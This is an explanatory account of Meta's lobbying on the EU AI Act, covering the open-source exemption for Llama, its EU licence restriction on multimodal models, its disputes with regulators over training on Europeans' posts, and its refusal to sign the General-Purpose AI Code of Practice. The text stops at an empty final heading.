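# Meta's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its refusal to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

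## 2021 to 2024: the AI Act takes shape and Meta argues for exempting open-weight models

On 18 July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), a voluntary set of rules for companies that build large AI models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the GPAI Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Kroet, 2025). By then, Meta had been arguing about the Act's contents for at least two years.

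The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft would regulate AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring or exam scoring, and leaving most alone. It did not directly address general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Creative Commons (2022), a non-profit known for its copyright licences, thought this was the right approach because anyone who built a high-risk product on such a model would have to comply anyway.

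The EU's other lawmakers disagreed. By August 2022 the Council, which represents member governments, was considering rules for GPAI models, including open-source ones. Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, called the plan harmful because it would create legal liability for people who give their models away. ChatGPT came out that November. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with duties for "foundation models", an older name for roughly the same thing as GPAI models. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

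The final text has two tiers of obligations. Under Article 53, every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can put a model below that threshold in the upper tier.

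Meta had a particular stake in the AI Act because of Llama, its family of open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it afterward. Meta was the leading Western company offering its best models this way, while OpenAI and Google kept theirs on their own servers. A rule that treated downloadable models differently would therefore matter more to Meta than to its rivals.

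### Meta's lobbyists and their budget

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, made most of Meta's public case. He was president of global affairs from 2022 until January 2025, when he announced that he would step down. Kaplan, his successor, had joined Facebook in 2011 after eight years in the administration of George W. Bush. Within weeks of the change, Kaplan was making the same argument, telling Europeans that "an open approach to AI" would help them compete, according to Euronews (2025). Markus Reinisch, who worked under both men, joined from Vodafone in March 2018, according to his World Governments Summit biography. He was still signing as vice president of public policy for Europe in *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?* (Reinisch, 2026).

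Aura Salla was Meta's head of EU affairs, its senior lobbyist in Brussels, from May 2020 to April 2023. Marco Pancini held the title by early 2024. His accreditation to the European Parliament started in September 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *Facebook ireland limited*, a copy of Meta's entry in the EU Transparency Register.

After leaving Meta, Salla won a seat in the Finnish parliament, then in 2024 one in the European Parliament for the centre-right European People's Party. In February 2026 she became the industry committee's rapporteur, or lead negotiator, on the Digital Omnibus, a bill to loosen EU data rules including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *Call to withdraw Aura Salla's appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), seven watchdog groups asked the committee to replace her. They pointed to two meetings she had held with Meta since her election, and to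 a declaration of interests that did not list her old job there as a possible conflict. Salla denied any bias and said she had filed her declarations correctly, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026).

That role is on a separate bill from the one amending the AI Act, for which Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) named Michael McNamara and Arba Kokalari as rapporteurs. Salla's bill would make it easier to train AI models on personal data, which would plainly benefit Meta. Member states backed that change in October 2026, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*. But Salla had left Meta two months before the Parliament adopted its position on foundation models, so she is a poor explanation for how the GPAI rules came out.

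Meta declared EU lobbying costs of between €9 million and €9.99 million for 2023, when the decisive negotiations took place. Its entry listed 41 people doing the equivalent of 18.45 full-time lobbying jobs. The budget has risen slightly since. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, drawing on a 2026 ranking, put it at €10 million, the most of any technology company and 135% above 2020. These figures do not separate out spending on the AI Act. Meta's entry also names dozens of other files, including crypto-assets and batteries, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the money went on Llama.

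### What Meta asked for

The most detailed record of Meta's demands is a 134-page table that it sent to member states during the final negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request to the Swedish government and described it in *Byte by byte* (2023). The negotiators were using a table with four columns, for the Commission, the Parliament, the Council and the draft agreement. Meta copied the layout and filled the fourth column with "Meta's suggestion", rewording dozens of articles and giving a reason for each change.

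The group quotes little of it, but two of Meta's positions are clear from the papers the group obtained. Meta opposed making developers disclose copyrighted training material, arguing that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", and it objected to reporting the environmental impact of its models. Google also objected to both requirements, while Microsoft wanted the copyright requirement removed and the environmental one narrowed. Neither of Meta's positions has much to do with openness, since a company that sells access to a closed model has the same reasons to hold them.

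Meta argued for openness mostly in public. In the *Financial Times* in July 2023, Clegg argued that a handful of corporate giants should not control the underlying technology. Fortune (2023) presented his piece alongside a more commercial explanation, compatible with Clegg's argument, from Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. Cornwall thought that Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that giving away a capable model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. In its reply to a US government consultation, Meta (2024) wrote that an open approach leads to safer products, faster innovation and a larger market.

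In a conversation with the US ambassador to Ireland, reported by The Irish Times, Clegg said Europe "just doesn't have the means" to build the infrastructure behind a foundation model, so it would have to rely on "the generosity of strangers" in the form of open models. He added that the AI Act predated public generative AI and that the authorities then had to "retrofit" it.

The second claim is right that the 2021 draft predated ChatGPT, but it is misleading about the rules that concerned Meta, which were in the GPAI chapter. The Parliament wrote its version of that chapter six months after ChatGPT's release, and negotiators settled the final version six months later, so even someone who thinks the chapter is bad need not think it was already out of date when it was agreed.

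Clegg's claim about dependence is stronger. Europe had its own developers, notably Mistral AI in Paris, which raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Aleph Alpha in Germany. But in February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft to train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers, which is close to the dependence Clegg described. The benefit European firms get from free models is a reason not to drive those models away, but it doesn't show that requiring developers to write documentation or publish a summary of training data would do so. Clegg's image of generous strangers also slightly weakens his case, since strangers can stop being generous. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU.

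Clegg pressed the case with governments directly. On 27 June 2024 he emailed Simon Harris, the Irish prime minister, an article he had written about Europe's economic decline. He told Harris that Europe should "embrace an open approach to AI development" so that its businesses and researchers could use tools they "wouldn't otherwise get their hands on". They met in Dublin on 5 December. The Irish Times' *Meta executive told Taoiseach Europe should have ‘open approach’ to AI development* reports the email from government records and the meeting from an official statement. According to that statement, Harris restated Ireland's commitment to well-resourced digital regulators and his wish for more innovation.

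The text of the AI Act was final by June 2024, so the email could not have changed it. Clegg was already discussing how the EU would apply the law. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said at a Brussels conference earlier that month that the test of the law was its content and whether regulators applied it in line with the reality of the technology. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Avoid AI regulatory fragmentation, Meta urges EU and global policymakers*, covered the same appeal for the EU to keep its rules in step with international ones.

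### Who moved the text

Meta's register entry shows six meetings in 2023 with commissioners or their cabinets at which AI was on the agenda, including one in San Francisco with Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. The only two meetings about AI alone took place on 30 November, with a member of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's cabinet, and on 1 December, about a week before the final deal. Such lists omit meetings with junior officials and contact with national governments, which received the 134-page table.

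Others had more meetings at that level, including Google, which reported ten on AI by the autumn of 2023. In the Parliament, Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had far more meetings than anyone else. Meta was a member of the Chamber and of DigitalEurope, a trade body behind a joint statement on AI regulation. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* reported that the statement warned of European start-ups being regulated "out of existence". Trade bodies give a company a second way to lobby, but they also represent its competitors, and their members had different interests on open models.

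The large companies disagreed about tiers. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended that negotiators reject a separate tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". Days earlier, Microsoft had asked for rules on only the most capable models.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) saw European start-ups as the main influence, concluding that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It insisted in its papers that the law should cover applications and not models, a position the German government took up. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister with influence over President Macron. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation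 of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

This is decent circumstantial evidence for why Paris and Berlin took their position. It explains the final text less well, because the three governments did not get what they wanted. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, describes self-regulation through codes of conduct as "the version that prevailed" in December 2023. That is wrong, because both tiers contain binding duties. The outcome is closer to a compromise that researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023) published a week earlier. It combined transparency duties for every foundation model, which they found in all the main negotiating positions, with stricter duties for a high-impact tier. Still, the Parliament lost a good deal, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's director, called the result "perfectly manageable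 for us".

Corporate Europe Observatory also relays a journalist's observation that the American giants lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". That may be true of Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't fit well with Meta's two late meetings on AI.

The groundwork for the open-source exemption came from outside Meta. The Parliament's draft already exempted open-source components, and in July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION and others asked for clearer and wider protection in a joint paper, Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Meta did not sign it. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that the Parliament's exemption did not cover the models themselves. The December deal extended it to models. Meta wanted that result and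 may well have asked for it in its table, but nothing published so far shows that Meta's drafting produced it.

### The open-source exemption

Readers often confuse the AI Act's several provisions on open source. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI *systems*, meaning finished applications, unless they fall under the prohibitions, the high-risk rules or certain transparency duties. The relevant clause for a model like Llama is Article 53(2), which is much narrower.

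To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. A provider that meets both conditions does not have to give technical documentation to the authorities or information to companies building on the model. Under Article 54, if the provider is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

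| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
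| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. Publishing a model with its architecture already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. But it reveals little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, so under recital 104 the duties on those two subjects remain. Meta had lobbied against similar duties.

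For a related reason, the exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. The upper-tier duties require developers to find and reduce dangers, and publishing the weights is no substitute for that. Release also makes problems harder to correct. Under Recital 112, developers should give early notice of large models, especially those they plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards. Defenders of open models would reply, fairly, that outside researchers find flaws faster when they can inspect the weights, but finding a flaw does not fix the copies already on other people's computers.

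Where the line falls is a matter of arithmetic. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, the flagship it released in July 2024. So:

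6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reports the same total, which is nearly four times the threshold. It put Meta's best model in the upper tier just over a week before the AI Act came into force. In March 2024, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, GPT-4 had been the only model in the world above the threshold. The smaller models in Meta's release fell below it. On the same number of tokens, the 70-billion-parameter version comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. A model trained on that much data crosses the threshold at roughly 107 billion parameters.

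The exemption therefore did not help Meta with the model that mattered most to its competitive position against OpenAI and Google. It exempted the smaller Llama models from some paperwork, but only if their licence qualified.

### Whether Llama's licence qualifies

Meta calls Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, has rejected that label since Llama 2 was released in July 2023. Under the OSI's definition, a licence can't discriminate against people or fields of use. Meta's licence does both, because it bars a list of uses and requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission.

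In April 2025 thirty-one members of the European Parliament took up the objection in a letter to the Commission, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), which the OSI hosts. The signatories included McNamara and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament. They wrote that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems, forced anyone who built a highly successful product on it to negotiate with Meta, and withheld information about training data that small firms would need to comply with the law themselves.

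Some of this criticism was imprecise. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has let developers train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The user limit applies only to companies that were already over it on the release date, so it does not affect a start-up that grows past it later. But the main complaint holds, because a licence that excludes particular users is restrictive even if there are few of them.

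Meta responded in October 2024, after the OSI published a definition specifically for AI. It told *The Verge* that it disagreed with the new definition, and that there was no single definition because the older ones did not capture the complexity of modern models. That is a reasonable reply on training data, since specialists disagree about how much a developer must release. But it does not justify the user limit, which also violates the old definition.

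In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, the programmer Willison (2025) considered a theory that Meta kept calling Llama open source because the AI Act rewards the label without adopting the OSI's definition. He found the theory credible after asking a language model to search the law for him. He then added a reader's correction that Meta had been stretching the term since at least 2017, with a programming tool called React. The law is also less permissive than the theory requires. Recital 102, which Willison quotes, lets a free licence require credit to the original provider and the same or comparable terms for redistribution, but it does not list a cap on users.

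The Commission addressed this in guidelines it published on 18 July 2025, the day Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they offered open-source models relief "under certain circumstances". A licence does not qualify if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or restricts use above a certain number of users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on the Commission's reading the 700-million-user clause alone disqualifies Llama, and Meta must provide full documentation for its small models as well as its large ones.

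## 2024: Meta withholds its multimodal Llama models from the EU

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train Llama on posts, comments and photos that adults in Europe had made public on Facebook and Instagram. It began notifying users on 22 May, and by 10 June it had sent more than two billion in-app messages and emails with a link to an objection form. Meta was due to start training on 26 June, using the public posts of everyone who had not objected.

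On 6 June noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in ten EU countries and Norway (Harte, 2024, *NOYB lodges 11 EU Complaints About How Personal Data will be Used*). Eight days later Meta paused the plan. Some reports called this an order, but Meta's own account, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), said the Irish regulator had requested it on behalf of its European counterparts. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had also asked for a pause (ICO, 2024, *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI*). Fratta added that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being.

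A month later, on 17 July, Meta told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal version of its open-weight Llama model in the coming months, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta would also withhold later multimodal models from the EU but would still offer Europeans a larger text-only model.

### Which law Meta meant

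Meta's statement did not name a law. heise online, in its article *Meta*, could not establish whether the problem was the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Axios reported that it was the GDPR, as did a Guardian article that the Irish Examiner ran as *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans to release advanced AI*.

Meta's releases support the explanation that it was worried mainly about the GDPR rather than the AI Act. Within a week of the announcement, it released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, even though that model was in the AI Act's upper tier. The smallest vision model it later withheld had 11 billion parameters and was far below the threshold for that tier.

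Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, it must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Meta relied on legitimate interest, which let it use people's data unless they opted out. If it had relied on consent, it would have had to leave out the data of everyone who ignored its message.

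Hardly anyone disputes that building a better product is a lawful interest, so the argument is about the other two conditions. Meta said it needed European posts to teach its models regional languages and cultural references, that the posts were already public, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* recounts noyb's reply that Meta could offer its AI in Europe if it simply asked users for consent.

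In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) raised two further objections to an opt-out. People who appear in someone else's post cannot object to its use, including people who have never had an account. Researchers have also extracted personal details and near-verbatim text from trained models, including versions of Llama, so a post may resurface after its author has deleted it. Both are good objections, though the second applies to any model trained on web pages, including models from companies that never notified anyone.

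Meta's explanation looked weaker because it planned to release the multimodal model in the UK, where data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted this contrast in its opening line. The British regulator had also asked for the same pause in training. Meta replied that EU regulators took much longer to interpret the law. This argument has some merit, because a company in Britain deals with one regulator, whereas in the EU other national authorities can intervene after the lead authority has reached a view. The Irish Examiner reported that Meta feared such intervention.

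### The public campaign

In August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of Spotify, published *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* in *The Economist*. They repeated Clegg's case for openness and complained that privacy regulators were "unable to agree among themselves" on how the GDPR applied. As a result, they wrote, Meta "won't be able to release" its multimodal Llama in Europe. That wording is misleading, because regulators had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts but had not forbidden it to release a model.

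The GDPR was the only law the two men named, but they also criticised "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms", a common complaint about the AI Act. Many readers took the article as an attack on the Act. The Decoder's *Meta and Spotify CEOs slam EU's AI rules* treated it as one and suggested that Meta wanted to avoid disclosing its training data.

An open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024), followed on 19 September. Meta coordinated it, according to Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), and it ran as an advertisement in the *Financial Times*, according to PYMNTS's *Meta, Ericsson Lead Industry Push for Cohesive AI Rules in Europe* (2024). The signatories included Zuckerberg, Ek, the heads of Ericsson, SAP, Klarna and thyssenkrupp, and several academics and think-tank researchers. Francesco Milleri of EssilorLuxottica also signed. His company owns Ray-Ban, and Meta wanted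 to use the multimodal models in products including Ray-Ban's smart glasses.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha did not sign the letter. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quotes Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, who noted the American companies' absence and found the letter confusingly vague about which rules conflicted. Meta said Google and OpenAI had already trained on European data. If so, they may have seen little to gain from drawing attention to the issue.

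The letter's signatories asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would allow companies to train AI on European data. A quick refusal from every regulator would have given companies certainty, but it would not have satisfied the signatories.

### How the restriction worked

Six days after the letter, on 25 September, Meta released Llama 3.2 with the restriction in its terms. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models if users follow a separate use policy. That policy, which appears in full on Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* download page, ends with a clause that withholds the section 1(a) rights to any multimodal model from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The clause does not apply to end users of a product that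 contains such a model.

The clause covers only multimodal models, so text-only models were unaffected. Meta had built the vision models by attaching a separately trained adapter, which feeds in information from images, to the text-only Llama 3.1. Europeans could already use Llama 3.1, so Meta was in effect withholding the adapter from them. According to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Meta also had the model-sharing site Hugging Face block downloads from the EU.

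Suppose a start-up in Berlin wants to sell an app that reads photographed invoices. Under the policy, the start-up can't run the vision model on its own servers, adapt it to German invoices or put it in the app. It can use a text-only Llama but would need another company's software to read the image first.

A company in Chicago with the same idea may build the app on the vision model and sell it to customers in Germany, who count as end users. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms this and adds that such a company may have developers in its EU office do the work. Those developers could therefore use the model for their American employer, but not for their own projects.

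Meta's final terms excluded European developers but let their foreign competitors sell to Europeans. This was more generous to American companies than early reports had suggested. Axios had warned that companies outside the EU might be unable to offer products there, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, a news item from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, said they would be unable to.

### Legal caution or pressure on regulators

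DeepLearning.AI attributed the decision to legal caution, saying Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under privacy law. Good evidence supports part of this explanation. Regulators had just intervened, noyb had complained in eleven countries, and the Irish authority had previously fined Facebook €1.2 billion over data transfers to the United States. In the same week as the Axios report, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil after the government objected to its use of personal data. Withholding the models was also a disadvantage for Meta, which wanted them in its own products.

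But caution explains the pause in training much better than it explains the licence. The Irish Examiner reported that Meta had not trained the text-only models on EU users' posts from its platforms. If Meta also left those posts out of the multimodal models' training data, the dispute over using the posts did not affect those models. If it included them, any breach would have happened during training, and banning downloads in the EU would not have undone it.

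The two could be connected if a trained model itself contains personal data, because distributing the model might then also need a legal ground under the GDPR. Whether models contain personal data was unsettled in 2024. Hamburg's data protection authority published a paper that July concluding that language models do not count as personal data, then abandoned that position in court the following May, according to Pesch. Meta's licence offers some support for this explanation, since users in Europe contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary and most others contract with the American parent. By excluding EU developers, Meta kept its Irish subsidiary from licensing the models to them.

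The details don't fit that explanation well, though. The clause covers the EU but not Norway, where the GDPR also applies and where noyb had filed one of its complaints. A Norwegian developer would still contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary. Leaving out Norway may just be loose drafting. The exception for end users is harder to explain, because if the model did reproduce someone's personal data, it could do so just as easily in an American company's app.

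GZERO Media called the open letter "a pressure campaign with few specifics", and the sequence of events supports applying that description to the restriction too. Meta announced the restriction to a news site before releasing the model, applied it to future models regardless of their training data, and within weeks was citing it as proof that Europe needed different regulation. Much of the harm fell on European companies, whose complaints would carry more weight in Brussels than Meta's. Most likely, Meta's dispute over training data posed a real legal risk, and the company chose a response that also put pressure on the regulators.

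### 2025: Llama 4 and the return to training on Europeans' posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, for a common position in September 2024. The board adopted its opinion in December. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) overstates the opinion by saying it "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the opinion provided general criteria for regulators to apply, and Meta revised its plan afterwards. The company made the objection form easier to use, gave users more notice, and strengthened its measures for removing identifying details and filtering the data.

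Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta had not yet started training on Europeans' posts, though nine months earlier it had said it could not launch without doing so.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with the same EU clause, changed only in the version number, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB. The effect was larger this time because both models in the release, Scout and Maverick, were multimodal, so EU developers had no text-only alternative from the new generation. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's discussion page *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* cited the exclusion of Europeans as another reason to stop calling Llama open source.

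IO+, a Dutch technology site, attributed the exclusion to the AI Act. This explanation was more plausible than in 2024, since the Act's duties for GPAI models were due to apply from August 2025. But those duties cover models on the EU market wherever the developer is based, and Meta was still letting American companies sell products containing Llama 4 in the EU. Privacy remained a possible reason, because Llama 4's training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and conversations with Meta AI, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, and posts by people outside Europe can easily mention or show Europeans.

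On 14 April Meta announced that from 27 May it would train on EU users' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. Hamburg's regulator opened its own urgent proceedings to block training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Meta had said it feared this kind of intervention by a second authority, and Hamburg's action is the best evidence that the fear was reasonable.

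The Irish regulator, by contrast, raised no objection to the start date. On 21 May, the day before the Cologne hearing, it listed Meta's improvements and required a report on the safeguards by October. The court refused the injunction on 23 May. After a summary review, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it, and gave weight to the opt-out and the removal of identifying details. It also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which bars large platforms from combining personal data across their services. The court reasoned that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not count as combining data, because Meta was not linking data about the same person.

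Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. One of the most contested points was sensitive data, such as health information. The GDPR protects this data under a separate article that does not list legitimate interest as a ground, yet the court allowed Meta to use the data. Pesch also criticised the court for relying on a one-page statement from the Irish regulator that cited no provision of the GDPR. Two attendees told Pesch that the judges had said at the hearing that Meta's plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act. One was on the losing side, but Pesch found their accounts consistent.

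Hamburg dropped its proceedings after the ruling, citing the need for a consistent European position, and Meta began training on 27 May. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a second application because the Dutch foundation behind it had waited too long to claim urgency. Neither case settled whether the training was lawful, since the Cologne ruling was preliminary and the second court did not consider the question. Even so, less than a year after the pause, Meta in practice had the permission it had sought. It did not lift the restriction on EU developers, which its FAQ still lists for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

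## February to August 2025: Meta rejects the GPAI Code

While Meta was negotiating with privacy regulators over training data, the Commission was working out how developers should comply with the AI Act. The Act describes the duties for GPAI models only briefly. Article 53, for example, requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law but doesn't explain what a good policy contains. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the GPAI Code as non-binding technical guidance on how developers can carry out their duties.

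The Commission chose thirteen independent experts to write the Code, and they started in September 2024. More than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups contributed, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for GPAI models began to apply.

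According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of GPAI models. The transparency chapter is mainly a form for documenting each model, which developers covered by the open-source exemption largely don't need. The copyright chapter turns the required policy into a list of measures. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Llama 3.1 405B probably made Meta one of them.

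A company that signs the GPAI Code can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments and will be patient with those that need time to put every measure in place. A company can leave out a chapter, but it then can't use the Code to show that it meets the duties that chapter covers. It can also withdraw its signature at any time.

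### Kaplan's criticism of the draft

On 4 February 2025, five months before the final text of the GPAI Code, Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at Meta's EU Innovation Day in Brussels and said it added "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". In *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*, Stieffatre (2025) interpreted this as a declaration that Meta would not sign.

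Kaplan was talking about the second draft, from December 2024, which much of the industry disliked. In January, eight technology lobby groups had told the Commission that the draft contained requirements that were not in the AI Act. Kent Walker, who runs global affairs at Google, saw it as a "step in the wrong direction", according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to compulsory third-party risk assessments, checks on the copyright status of acquired datasets, reports every six months, and performance indicators that it says would distract engineers from safety work. The paper is unsigned and names no company as its author, so it is evidence of the industry's objections but not of Meta's in particular.

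The experts addressed some of these complaints. For the third draft, in March, they concentrated on simplifying the text, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission offered model developers their own workshops. By July the experts had dropped the separate duty to check datasets obtained from others. The final safety chapter has no compulsory performance indicators, and developers have to publish summaries of their safety reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Developers must still send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it.

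Bitkom (2025), a German trade body whose members include Meta, said the final text was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law. It saw the code as a chance to create legal certainty, but complained about broad, vaguely worded duties to check for risks.

Meta also asked for a pause in implementing the AI Act before it had seen the final GPAI Code. Between 19 May and 13 June, it sent a two-page paper to two German ministries and to members of the Bundestag, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The register entry describes Meta as requesting both the pause and better consistency with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

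### The refusal and the "Stop the Clock" letter

Kaplan announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July, eight days after the GPAI Code was published. TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reproduces his statement, which begins, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He said Meta had carefully reviewed the Code and would not sign it because it created legal uncertainties for model developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build businesses on them.

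His warning about European companies is the least convincing part. The GPAI Code applies to model developers, not their customers, and its transparency chapter would give those customers more information. The customers would suffer only if model developers withheld or delayed models in response. Meta was already withholding Llama 4 from EU developers three months before the final GPAI Code came out.

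Kaplan said that businesses across Europe had "spoken out against this regulation", and cited an open letter called "Stop the Clock". More than 40 chief executives had published the letter on 3 July (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They asked the Commission to postpone the duties for GPAI models and high-risk systems by two years, so that companies could prepare and lawmakers could simplify the rules.

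That request differs from a refusal to sign. The executives wrote a week before the final text came out, so they can't have been rejecting its contents. They complained, among other things, that the "much anticipated code of practice has yet to be released". Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, noted in *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) that they did not question the need for regulation but were worried about legal certainty. Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs signed the letter and later the GPAI Code.

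Kaplan also seems to have got some of the names wrong. In TheFly's version of his statement, the 44 companies include Bosch, Siemens and SAP. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Siemens Energy, a separate company, but not Bosch or SAP. SAP's chief executive had signed the letter that Meta coordinated in 2024, so Kaplan may have confused the two letters. This doesn't affect his argument much, because Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz did sign. The Commission ruled out the pause the companies had requested.

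### Whether the GPAI Code goes beyond the AI Act

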